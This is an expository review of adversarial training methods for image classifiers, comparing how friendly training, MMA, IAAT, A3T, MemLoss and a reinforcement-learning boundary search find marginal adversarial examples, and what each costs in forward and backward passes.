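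The robustness gained at large ε was partly specific to PGD. When ε exceeded about 0.075, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack fell for both kinds of training, even where accuracy under PGD was rising. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the two attacks following the gradients of different losses, so a network trained on one attack's examples may not resist the other's.

They answer the objection by arguing that the attack is weak only while the network is weak, as in curriculum learning, where a network learns from easy examples before hard ones. Early in training, the boundary is close to most images, so a few steps are enough to cross it. Training on those examples pushes the boundary outward, and the next attack needs more steps. The average number of steps per image did rise during training, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when the learning rate was cut to a tenth.

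Two earlier methods also made the attack harder over time, one by increasing the number of PGD steps and the other by requiring the attack to get closer to a maximum of the loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that both need a hand-tuned schedule, while the length of their own attack adjusts to the network's predictions. But their best networks also used a schedule, raising τ at epochs 50 and 90 of 120 in the PGD version and at epochs 30, 50 and 70 of 85 in the TRADES version.

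Longer attacks also don't prove that the network is becoming more robust on new images, because the step counts come from training images. In Hameed and Buesser's PGD run, the network fitted its training images much more confidently after the first cut in the learning rate, and robust accuracy on test images fell. Some of the jumps in attack length could therefore reflect memorization.

The curriculum also doesn't work for every image. If an image's margin stays small, the attack keeps stopping after a step or two, so the image gets little robustness training, as it does with a small ε in IAAT. The reply is convincing for images whose margins grow, but for the others early stopping is a weaker attack.

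Later work by another group also suggests a trade-off. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) added early-stopped PGD to TRADES and to their own method, ARoW, and reported that it helped both. For a ResNet-18 trained with ARoW, they compared early stopping with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights. Early stopping gave higher clean accuracy (86.21% against 84.98%) but lower accuracy under PGD-20 (53.37% against 55.55%).

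### Stopping before the boundary

Friendly training stops an attack early only after the model makes a wrong prediction, so a successful attack always ends on the wrong side of the boundary. A limit on the loss can end the attack sooner. In *Robust sensible adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, Kim and Wang train with implicit loss truncation, which limits the loss instead of counting steps after a mistake.

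A loss limit keeps an image inside the boundary if the limit is low enough. When the cross-entropy loss is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the correct class has a probability above one half, so no other class can have a higher one. In the linear example, an attack that returned the last point with a loss below this limit would return the point from the fourth step, where the loss is 0.31, while friendly training with τ = 0 returns the point from the fifth.

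With ten classes, the correct class can still be the most likely with a probability only slightly above 10%, which gives a loss of about 2.3. A loss limit of 0.69 would therefore stop some attacks well short of the boundary, and a higher limit would let others cross it.

Kim and Wang tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report high clean accuracy, robustness against various attacks, and little sensitivity to the method's one setting. They also report that training did not collapse, even for small networks. The low sensitivity would be a practical advantage over friendly training, where changing τ from 0 to 1 is enough to affect both clean and robust accuracy.

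### Moderate margins

Friendly training inspired several other methods that treat images differently according to their position relative to the boundary. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, return to separate perturbation sizes but sort the images into three groups instead of fitting a size to each one. They estimate margins with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards its nearest part. Misclassified images get an ε of zero, and the rest get the following sizes:

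- The 40% of images closest to the boundary share the largest margin in their group.
- The next 30% share the average margin in theirs.
- The furthest 30% share the smallest margin in theirs.

If the estimates were exact, this rule would let the attack push nearly all images in the closest group past the boundary and almost none in the furthest group. So it limits how far the attack pushes near-boundary images past the boundary, but doesn't stop the attack there.

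To save computation, the experiments sorted images into three groups by their largest class score instead of their margin, with thresholds of 2 and 6 and perturbation sizes of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255. The largest score is a fragile substitute for the margin because adding 3 to all ten scores would move many images into another group without changing any probability or margin.

The method also uses a second network as a guide, which was adversarially trained at a smaller ε of 6/255. During training, a penalty keeps the new network's scores on clean images close to the guide's. Liang and colleagues expected a network trained at a smaller ε to keep more of an ordinary network's decision boundary, and so more of its clean accuracy.

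On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 reached 85.32% clean accuracy and 55.58% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 83.50% and 52.69% for standard adversarial training. Its advantage was 2.9 points under PGD-20 but only 1.1 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack. On SVHN, clean accuracy was 93.45% compared with 92.47%, and accuracy under PGD-20 was 62.20% compared with 58.52%.

Part of this gain comes from Liang and colleagues' modified loss, because robustness was lower when they replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy. As for the perturbations, the number of images given smaller ones seems to matter more than their exact size. Raising the size for the closest group from 3/255 to 7/255 changed clean accuracy by less than 0.6 points and robust accuracy by about 0.5. Raising the threshold that defines this group from 2 to 4 had a much larger effect, increasing clean accuracy to 87.71% and reducing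 robust accuracy to 52.13%.

### Misclassified images

An ordinary attack moves a misclassified image further from the boundary, because it raises the loss on the true label, which the network already rejects. Friendly training with τ = 0 leaves such an image unaltered, but with τ = 3 it still moves it three steps further away. *A3T* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2022) instead raises the loss on the class that the network predicts, which usually moves a misclassified image towards the boundary, and then trains on the result with the true label. For correctly classified images, the predicted and true labels are the same, so the attack is unchanged.

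Altinisik and colleagues give an example in which the boundary is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and the point $(0.2, 0.3)$, which lies below the line, belongs to the class above it. With an ε of 0.1, the ordinary attack lowers both values to $(0.1, 0.2)$. A3T raises them to $(0.3, 0.4)$, which increases their sum from 0.5 to 0.7 and moves the point closer to the boundary. They prove that for a linear model with two classes, the point A3T produces is never further from the boundary than the one the ordinary attack produces.

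The proof doesn't guarantee that the point is marginal. With an ε of 0.4, A3T would produce $(0.6, 0.7)$, which is past the boundary on the correct side. With more than two classes, moving away from the predicted class could also lead to a different wrong class.

On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained with A3T reached 88.98% clean accuracy, compared with 84.24% for MART with the same cross-entropy loss. At their best epochs, MART was more robust to PGD-20, with 56.27% accuracy against A3T's 54.59%. By the end of training, the two were almost equal, at 52.22% and 52.39%. A3T also appears to beat standard adversarial training by about two points on both measures, but the A3T and standard networks may not share a training recipe, because the standard network's clean accuracy, 87.30%, matches the figure that Zhang and colleagues took from earlier work.

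A3T also worked on text. Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on six classification tasks and attacked its internal representation of the words. A3T averaged 88.4% clean accuracy and 51.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 84.4% and 49.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Most of the gain in clean accuracy came from one task, on which ordinary adversarial training had cut accuracy from 88.7% to 69.8%.

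According to Altinisik and colleagues, the public code for customized adversarial training shows that Cheng and colleagues reported robust accuracy on training images instead of test images. A rerun gave 86.16% clean accuracy, far below the published 93.48%, and robust accuracy in line with other methods. The method's high published robustness figures should therefore be disregarded.

### Boundary examples alongside full attacks

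A program can also save the first misclassified image from a PGD run and let the attack continue. Hameed and Buesser train on both that image and the final one. They started with two existing methods that counter the decline in robustness late in training but tend to lower clean accuracy. One is temporal ensembling, which penalizes the network when its prediction departs from a running average of its earlier predictions. The other is a form of adversarial weight perturbation applied to images with a low loss.

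Adding a loss on clean images restored some clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Hameed and Buesser therefore used the boundary example $x'$ in place of the clean image. With temporal ensembling, the loss for one image is

$$L(x', y) + w\,\lVert p(x') - \hat{z}(x') \rVert_2^2 + L(\tilde{x}, y) + w\,\lVert p(\tilde{x}) - \hat{z}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the final image from the full attack, $p$ is the list of class probabilities, $\hat{z}$ is the normalized running average and $w$ is a weight. The two terms with $x'$ are new.

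The table shows their results for a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs. Each pair of figures is clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling | 82.11% / 55.69% | 56.43% / 32.07% | 89.17% / 53.21% |
| With boundary examples | 83.99% / 55.26% | 58.78% / 31.59% | 91.58% / 50.94% |
| Both remedies | 81.06% / 58.48% | 56.60% / 33.02% | 91.53% / 60.33% |
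| With boundary examples | 83.71% / 59.20% | 62.50% / 31.95% | 92.43% / 60.07% |

Clean accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by between 0.9 and 5.9 points. Robust accuracy fell in five of them, usually by about a point or less. The figures are from the best epoch, chosen using the test images, so they are probably slightly optimistic for every method.

Training here still includes the full attack, so a network can benefit from marginal examples without giving up strong ones. But the marginal examples make up part of the loss, which may be why robustness usually fell. On SVHN with temporal ensembling alone, it fell by 2.3 points, almost as much as clean accuracy rose.

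## Counting the cost of the search

Nie and colleagues say that searching for marginal examples takes extra computation, while Zhang and colleagues say that early-stopped PGD saves computation. Both are right, because they compare with different baselines. Locating the decision boundary precisely takes more computation than a fixed-size attack of the same kind. But attacks differ so much in how much computation they need that finding a marginal example with a simple attack can take less than generating a fixed-size example with PGD-10.

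The computing time for the search depends on how many passes it makes and whether they are forward or backward. A backward pass usually takes at least as long as a forward pass, and longer still when it computes gradients for the weights as well as the pixels.

### Fixed steps and bisection

In the simplest search, the program computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves the image along the gradient's sign. Testing each distance then takes one forward pass and no backward pass, so the total computation depends on how many distances the program tests.

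In the linear model from earlier, a shift of η gives a score lead of $s = 8 - 7\eta$. A hit is a confidence gap $\tanh(s/2)$ between 0 and 0.1, which requires η between about 1.114 and 1.143. With steps of 0.1, the eleventh step reaches 1.1, where the gap is still 0.149, and the twelfth crosses the boundary. If the program then steps back, it alternates between 1.1 and 1.2 and never finds a hit. With steps of 0.02, it finds one on the 56th step.

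Bisection starts with a range that contains the boundary, here 0 to 2, and tests the midpoint. If the prediction there is correct, it keeps the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half.

| Evaluation | η | Confidence gap | Gap with weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.462 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.848 | −1.000 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −0.358 | −0.999 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 0.062 (hit) | 0.555 |
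| 5 | 1.1875 | | −0.916 |
| 6 | 1.15625 | | −0.437 |
| 7 | 1.140625 | | 0.078 (hit) |

Bisection finds a point in the target window on the fourth evaluation. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 10 makes the window ten times narrower, but bisection then needs only three more evaluations.

Let $R$ be the length of the range and $w$ the width of the window. Fixed steps are certain to land in the window only if they are no longer than $w$, so the search may need up to $R/w$ of them. Bisection needs at most $\log_2(R/w)$ evaluations, rounded up, because the window always lies inside the remaining range. For the original model, the limits are 70 fixed steps and 7 bisection evaluations. With the larger weights, they are 698 and 10.

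Nie and colleagues object that the upper end of the range is hard to choose and that too large a value adds evaluations, but doubling the range adds only one. The greater danger in a deep network is that the prediction may change more than once along a long line, and bisection can then find a later crossing instead of the first.

They also ran both searches on the 9,914 correctly classified MNIST test digits. The last two columns below follow from their totals.

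| Search | Most evaluations allowed | Digits hit | Evaluations per digit | Evaluations per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.03 | 10 | 7% | 9.7 | 135 |
| Steps of 0.01 | 30 | 20% | 27.4 | 135 |
| Bisection | 5 | 41% | 4.6 | 11 |
| Bisection | 10 | 85% | 6.0 | 7 |

Cutting the step to a third nearly tripled both the hits and the evaluations, so the number of evaluations per hit stayed the same. Allowing bisection more evaluations reduced the number needed per hit, because a search that reaches its limit one halving too soon has used almost as much computation as a successful one. The next section compares these results with those of a search that a second network learns to do.

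### Passes per image in each training method

The table below counts the passes for one correctly classified image, including those that update the weights. It assumes ten PGD steps and ten halvings, and counts a separate forward pass each time the algorithm classifies an image outside the attack.

| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 |
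| One gradient, then bisection | 12 | 2 |
| Friendly, τ = 0 | 3 to 11 | 2 to 11 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 11 |
| PGD-10 plus its first misclassified image | 12 | 12 |
| MMA | 24 | 12 |
| IAAT, two PGD runs | 23 | 21 |
| IAAT, three PGD runs | 34 | 31 |

Bisection after a single gradient takes ten more forward passes than FGSM training, which uses the same gradient. It takes one more forward pass than PGD-10 training but nine fewer backward passes, so it should be clearly faster than PGD-10, though less likely to find the nearest boundary point.

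Early-stopped PGD can take less computation than the full attack because checking for a wrong prediction adds almost none. Each PGD step already needs a forward pass to compute the gradient, and that pass also gives the prediction. If the attack succeeds after five steps, it has taken five backward passes and six forward passes, the last of which detects the mistake. Zhang and colleagues counted the backward passes their attack used on three networks and found that it needed fewer on average than full PGD, and that lower values of τ reduced the number.

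Hameed and Buesser take their boundary example from the first misclassification in an ordinary PGD run, so the attack takes no extra passes. Training on that example as well as the final one adds one forward and one backward pass.

MMA training, by contrast, needs both a PGD run and a bisection. Ding and colleagues run ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 or 40 on MNIST, then always halve the search interval ten times. If forward and backward passes take equally long, MMA training on CIFAR-10 takes about 1.6 times as long as PGD-10 training. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the ratio is about 1.5, because most of the additional passes are forward ones.

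Some of those forward passes probably achieve little. In the earlier example, six halvings instead of ten would have located the boundary to within 0.5/255, which may be precise enough when the direction is only approximate.

IAAT takes more computation because it tests each size with a complete PGD run instead of a single forward pass. In Balaji and colleagues' algorithm, every image needs one run to test the larger size and one to produce the training example. If PGD succeeds at the larger size, the algorithm also tests the current ε, which takes a third run. Once an image's ε has settled, PGD succeeds at the larger size, so the image needs three runs in every epoch.

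Misclassified images also need three, since PGD normally leaves them misclassified at either size. As written, the algorithm attacks these images before it checks whether the network classified the originals correctly, and then trains on the originals. MMA training avoids these unneeded attacks by classifying the batch first.

The repeated PGD runs have the advantage that each can find a new direction for the size it is testing, whereas MMA's bisection searches only along the direction that PGD found at the stored length. Customized adversarial training also tests sizes with PGD, but needs only one run per image because it never considers a smaller ε.

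On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues reduced the computation by choosing ε with PGD-10 and running PGD-30 only to make the training example. This takes 41 or 51 backward passes, compared with 31 for training at a fixed ε and 61 or 91 if every run had 30 steps. The shorter attack may overestimate how large ε can be. If it used the longer attack's step size of 1/255, it could move a pixel value by at most 10/255 from its starting point, so it might fail at larger values of ε only because it had too few steps.

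### Searches for the nearest boundary point

Minimum-distance attacks look for the shortest successful perturbation directly, instead of the highest loss within a limit. They update the direction as they approach the boundary, so they can correct a poor first gradient, but each iteration takes at least one forward and one backward pass. Four of them are widely used:

- DeepFool repeats its steps towards a flat approximation of the boundary until the prediction changes.
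- FAB uses a similar approximation, but it pulls each new point towards the original image to keep the perturbation short.
- DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, follows the gradient but sets the perturbation's ℓ2 length separately. It shortens the perturbation after a wrong prediction and lengthens it after a correct one.
- FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, extends the same idea to ℓ∞ and other norms.

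Each iteration can take more computation when there are more classes. With ten classes, DeepFool and FAB approximate the boundary between the correct class and each of the other nine to find the nearest part, and each approximation takes a separate gradient. With 1,000 classes, they need 999 gradients unless the attack considers only the most likely classes.

Xu and colleagues say that searching for the closest point on the exact boundary takes too much computation to use in training, especially with many classes. They replace the highest wrong-class score with a smooth function of all the wrong-class scores, much as MMA training does. The search then needs only one gradient per iteration, regardless of the number of classes. However, the "soft" boundary it finds is always closer to the image than the true one, so the resulting examples are slightly inside the true boundary.

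The amount of computation also depends on the number of iterations. After each epoch, Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 training images using DDN with 1,000 steps, which takes 500,000 backward passes. Running PGD-10 on all 45,000 of their training images takes 450,000, so measuring 500 margins accurately took more backward passes than attacking the whole training set once.

Ding and colleagues point out that DDN could replace the search in MMA training. They also compared their ℓ2 networks with networks that others had trained on DDN examples, and found similar performance, even though the DDN network for CIFAR-10 was larger. The comparison does not show that a more exact search improves training, but it is a weak test because the two methods also differ in other ways. For instance, when the search finds no adversarial example, DDN training uses the clean image, while MMA training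 drops the marginal term and keeps the clean loss.

### Images that finish early

A graphics processor runs the attack on all the images in a batch at once. If one image reaches the boundary after two steps and another needs ten, the program can stop changing the first image after two steps. But unless the program also removes that image from the batch, every later pass still processes it, and the attack takes as long as if both images had needed ten steps.

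A batch of 128 images nearly always contains a slow one. If only 1% of images need all ten steps, the chance that a batch contains at least one of them is $1 - 0.99^{128}$, or 72%. If 10% do, only about one batch in 700,000 can finish early.

To save computation, the program has to remove finished images and continue with a smaller batch. Even then, the time may fall proportionally less than the number of passes, since small batches use the processor less efficiently. The counts from Zhang and colleagues and those for bisection on MNIST are averages per image, so they show the saving possible with such a program. When bisection always uses ten halvings, as in MMA training, every image finishes at the same time, so none can be removed early.

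The saving also shrinks as the network becomes more robust on its training images. In the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues, about 93.5% of training images were still classified correctly after PGD-10. An early-stopped attack with the same settings would run all ten steps on those images, so it would average more than nine steps per image.

### Reuse between epochs

MMA training and IAAT both store a perturbation size, ε, for each image, but only IAAT uses it to reduce the number of passes. Without the stored ε, IAAT would need about five PGD runs per image just to choose the size to within 1.9/255 in a range up to 32/255, even with bisection. The stored ε reduces this to one or two runs, but it follows the boundary slowly.

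MMA training always runs ten PGD steps and ten halvings, however accurate the stored length is. The stored length helps PGD choose a direction at about the right distance. The program could also bisect a narrower range around that length. Finding the boundary to within 0.03/255 takes seven halvings in a range of 2/255, compared with ten in the earlier range of almost 29/255. But this saves only three forward passes, which is small next to the PGD run, and the search would have to widen the range again whenever the boundary had moved outside it.

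Training can also store the altered images themselves. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss on each image's adversarial example from the previous epoch, giving more weight to examples where the network assigns the correct class a low probability. The paper correctly describes these examples as a new source of data that takes no extra computation to generate, but the method still runs a new ten-step PGD attack on every image in every epoch, so it doesn't save any search. The added loss takes another forward and backward pass, and the program has to store an altered copy of the whole training set.

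When Mahdi and colleagues added the method to TRADES on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 82.85% to 83.08%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 48.84% to 49.79%. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, at 2.55 points for clean accuracy and 2.26 points under AutoAttack.

Reusing an old example would save computation only if it replaced part of the new search, perhaps by giving PGD a starting point from which it needs fewer steps. The old example couldn't serve as a marginal example again unchanged, because the boundary moves. In a toy problem with two inputs, Mahdi and colleagues found that training in epoch 116 shifted the boundary enough to increase the error on the examples from epoch 115.

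### Reported training times

Pass counts leave out much of what determines a program's speed, so measured times are a useful check. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* reports average times per epoch for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using Nvidia V100 GPUs. The paper lists 20 PGD steps for every adversarial method.

| Training method | Seconds per epoch |
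|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49 |
| Friendly | 177 |
| IMA | 270 |
| MMA | 273 |
| GAIRAT | 377 |
| Adversarial, fixed size | 654 |
| TRADES | 677 |

IMA's average of 270 seconds per epoch is misleading because the first 200 of its 300 epochs were ordinary training. If those took 49 seconds each, an epoch of IMA training took about 712 seconds, or 9% longer than fixed-size training. IMA would be expected to take longer because, with data augmentation, which this experiment used, it runs all 20 PGD steps and then bisects between the original image and the final one, which requires about ten more forward passes than fixed-size training. Starting from an ordinarily trained network saves time because it skips the search for most of training, not because it makes the search faster.

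MMA training took less than half as long as fixed-size training, which is harder to explain. With 20 PGD steps, it should need at least as many passes on each correctly classified image. GAIRAT also runs PGD at a fixed size and differs in how it weights images in the loss, yet it took only 377 seconds. Differences between the programs may therefore account for much of the gap between methods in this table.

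Friendly training was 3.7 times as fast as fixed-size training, as one would expect if the program removed finished images or most batches finished early. But the ℓ2 limit of 3, six times the usual 0.5, favoured friendly training because the attack could reach the boundary for most images and stop. At the usual limit, more images would need every step.

Balaji and colleagues report much longer times for IAAT on ImageNet, even with the shorter attack for choosing ε and lower-precision arithmetic in the attacks. A ResNet-50 took 92 hours on 64 V100s, or 5,888 processor-hours. On 128 V100s, a ResNet-101 took 78 hours and a ResNet-152 took 94. They give no times for training at a fixed ε. The pass counts suggest that the ResNet-50 would have needed 61 to 73 hours at a fixed ε, after allowing for the 30 of 110 epochs that IAAT spent on its warm-up. This estimate assumes that forward and backward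 passes took equally long.

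## Learning the search by reinforcement learning

Bisection applies the same rule to every image and does not use the results of earlier searches. In 2021, Nie and colleagues replaced that rule with a small second network, trained on earlier searches to predict how far to move an image next. They present this as the first use of reinforcement learning to find marginal adversarial examples. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and uses the rewards to improve its policy, the rule that selects its actions.

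### How the policy sets the shift

As in the fixed-step and bisection searches, the program computes one gradient per image. It then repeats these steps:

1. The policy network takes four numbers as input: the probability of the correct class, the highest probability of any other class, the total shift so far and the most recent shift.
2. It outputs the next shift, which can be negative, and the program adds this to the total.
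3. The classifier evaluates the original image, moved by the new total along the gradient's sign.
4. The program computes the confidence gap and the reward. It stops if the gap is between 0 and 0.1 or the search has reached its maximum number of steps.

The paper's text gives this stopping rule, but the printed pseudocode reverses the loop condition. When the search ends, the program clips the total shift to between zero and a maximum, $\varepsilon_{\max}$.

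In the earlier linear model, where the score lead after a shift of η is $8 - 7\eta$, a first shift of 1 would bring the probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269. The next input to the policy would be (0.731, 0.269, 1, 1). If the policy then returned 0.13, the gap between the probabilities would be 0.045 and the search would end after two evaluations. A first shift of 1.5 would overshoot, and a good policy would then return about −0.37.

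The reward depends on the confidence gap $c$:

$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } 0 \le c \le 0.1 \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-|c|}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$P$ is a positive constant. Every miss subtracts between 0.5 and 0.73 from the total reward, so the total is highest when the search succeeds quickly. The main comparison uses $P = 10$, so a hit on the first evaluation gives a total reward of 10. Bisection's four evaluations in the linear model would give 8.10.

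$P$ has to be large enough that a late success still earns a positive total. For ten steps, Nie and colleagues put the minimum at about 7.3. They recommend staying close to it, and their experiments support this better than their argument does. A smaller $P$ generally gave a higher final hit rate, although a moderate increase sped up learning and extreme values ruined it. They argue that a smaller $P$ increases the ratio between the totals for a quick and a slow success, but the learning algorithm maximizes the average total, and the difference between the two totals is almost the same for any $P$.

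The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic. It trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the total reward that will follow an action. "Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping the actions varied, which helps the program find better actions. The algorithm also reuses stored steps from earlier searches, so it needs fewer new steps.

The policy becomes outdated as adversarial training changes the classifier's weights, so the program trains it again whenever its average hit rate over the last ten batches falls below 90%. Nie and colleagues observed that the policy needed only a few updates for every several hundred classifier updates.

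### A search along one line

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. Nie and colleagues prove this for their search. After $t$ shifts, the altered image is

$$x_t = x + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} \varepsilon_i\Big)\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The direction never changes, so the search only has to find one number, the total shift. Shifts of 1 and 0.13 lead to the same image as shifts of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.13. PGD computes a new direction at every step, so the same step lengths can add up to different perturbations.

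The proof treats the original image and its gradient as known, but the policy's input contains neither. Suppose the score lead is 1 after a single shift of 1. It could have fallen by 7 from 8, which leaves the image 0.143 from the boundary, or by 3 from 4, which leaves it 0.333 away. The four inputs are identical in both cases, so the policy can't choose the right shift for each and can only learn which shifts usually work. Adding the previous probabilities to the input would separate the two cases.

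### Evaluations on MNIST

Nie and colleagues trained the policy for one epoch on the training digits, then tested it on the same 9,914 MNIST digits as the other two searches. Fixed steps needed about 135 evaluations per hit, so bisection is the stronger baseline. The last column is calculated from their totals.

| Search | Most evaluations per digit | Digits hit | Total evaluations | Evaluations per hit |
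|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | 85.17% | 59,176 | 7.0 |
| Policy | 5 | 88.41% | 32,337 | 3.7 |
| Policy | 10 | 96.82% | 35,398 | 3.7 |

With at most five evaluations per digit, the policy hit more digits than bisection did with ten. Part of its advantage is that it missed less often. If every miss used all ten evaluations, misses account for a quarter of bisection's total evaluations. The policy's successful searches were also shorter, at about 3.4 evaluations compared with about 5.3 for bisection.

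These counts leave out the policy network, which runs before every evaluation. It has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, so each pass takes about 1.05 million multiplications, while a forward pass of the MNIST classifier takes only about 0.61 million. When both networks are counted, the learned search takes about 6.1 million multiplications per hit and bisection about 4.3 million, so the learned search takes more arithmetic than bisection on MNIST. The result would be different for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where a forward pass takes over half a billion multiplications and the policy adds almost nothing.

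The counts also leave out the policy's training. One epoch of that training covers 60,000 digits, which would take about 214,000 evaluations even at the trained policy's rate of 3.6 per digit. The policy saves 2.4 evaluations per digit compared with bisection, so it would have to search about 90,000 digits, or one and a half passes through the training set, to offset those evaluations. Updating the actor and critic takes further computation. Nie and colleagues don't report how often they retrained the policy during adversarial training, or how long any of their training took.

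### Interpolation as a rival

Bisection is also a weak baseline, because it uses only the sign of the confidence gap. Interpolation uses the gap's size too, by drawing a straight line between two measured values and testing the point where the line reaches zero.

Interpolating the confidence gap itself would help little, because the gap barely changes until the image is close to the boundary. In the linear model, the gaps at shifts of 0 and 2 are 0.999 and −0.995, so the line between them crosses zero near the midpoint, where bisection also starts. Repeated interpolation takes five evaluations to produce a hit, including the one at 2, while bisection takes four.

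The score lead is a better quantity to interpolate, and it needs no extra pass because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities in the policy's input. The leads at 0 and 2 are 8 and −6, and the line between them crosses zero at 1.143, exactly on the boundary. A program that tried a point slightly short of the crossing would get its hit on the second evaluation.

The gradient can save another evaluation. Ding and colleagues prove that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss equals the gradient of their smooth loss multiplied by $1 - p_y$. The search has already computed the cross-entropy gradient at the original image, so dividing it by $1 - p_y$ gives the slope of the smooth loss there. In the linear model, the lead starts at 8 and falls at a rate of 7, so the search can calculate straight away that it reaches zero at 8/7.

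This method works best on a linear model. In a deep network, the score lead can change nonlinearly along the line, and the policy may have learned from other images how it typically does so. Nie and colleagues showed that a search can do much better than bisection, but they did not test interpolation, so their results don't show that the search needs reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that there may be better ways to model the relation between the shift and the distance to the boundary.

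### Training with a single gradient

The search uses one gradient per image, so Nie and colleagues built it into fast adversarial training, which uses one attack step instead of ten. In early attempts at fast adversarial training, accuracy under PGD often dropped to 0% within a short time, even on the training images. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

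*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reported such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had fitted only the images that FGSM produces, as in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

*Fast is better than free* recommends starting FGSM from a random point, with a step of 1.25ε. In the experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), this delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was again 0% at ε = 10/255.

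They also found that the randomness itself was unnecessary. A random start shortens the average perturbation to about the ℓ2 length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that plain step gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a plain step of 8/255. In all three cases, training was stopped before any collapse.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes a different explanation, that a random start helps the network recover after a collapse. The test used FGSM without a random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever catastrophic overfitting began. Training collapsed and recovered several times but ended with a robust network, while ordinary fast training collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. Both explanations could be partly right, since shorter steps may prevent some collapses and a few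 stronger attacks may repair others.

The collapse coincides with a change in the gradients. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within ε of the image, as it is in a linear model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point within ε of it. The cosine of the angle between the two is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse, its average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

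$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x, y),\; \nabla_x L(x + \eta, y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is a random perturbation within ε. With this term, FGSM training did not collapse even at 32/255 or after 200 epochs.

Nie and colleagues train on the cross-entropy loss of the marginal examples plus λΩ, where λ is a weight. The λΩ term matters even more for their method than for ordinary FGSM training, because if the gradient turns sharply near an image, the line the policy searches may miss a boundary that is close in another direction. A stable gradient direction should also help interpolation by making the score lead fall more evenly along the line, although Ω doesn't constrain the gradient's size.

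The penalty takes a lot of computation because training has to differentiate through the gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown compared with FGSM training. If forward and backward passes take equally long, that is about 12 passes per image, compared with 22 for PGD-10 training. The policy adds an average of 3.6 evaluations per image on MNIST, which brings the total to about 16 passes, or 71% of PGD-10 training. If a batch has to wait for an image that needs ten evaluations, the total is 22, the same as PGD-10 training.

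Newer remedies might reduce the computation this requires. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several that don't use the alignment penalty. One, N-FGSM, omits the projection and uses stronger perturbations. Another, FGSM-MEP, starts each attack from information saved in earlier epochs.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Nie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 20 on SVHN. On SVHN, most of the methods, including their own, got stuck at about 23% accuracy unless training began with small perturbations, so they raised the perturbation size from zero over the first five epochs. They don't state the perturbation size of the test attacks, but it was probably 8/255, because their network trained with PGD-10 had 50.74% accuracy under PGD-50, close to the 50.48% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured at 8/255 on a similar network.

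| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | SVHN clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, ε = 8/255 | 80.86% | 52.05% | 50.74% | 91.31% | 59.77% | 57.20% |
| FGSM with GradAlign, ε = 8/255 | 81.80% | 50.83% | 48.14% | 91.13% | 52.93% | 47.95% |
| Policy, ε_max = 8/255 | 87.52% | 50.86% | 44.03% | 94.40% | 55.14% | 43.37% |
| Policy, ε_max = 10/255 | 85.80% | 55.73% | 49.78% | 93.96% | 56.45% | 45.46% |

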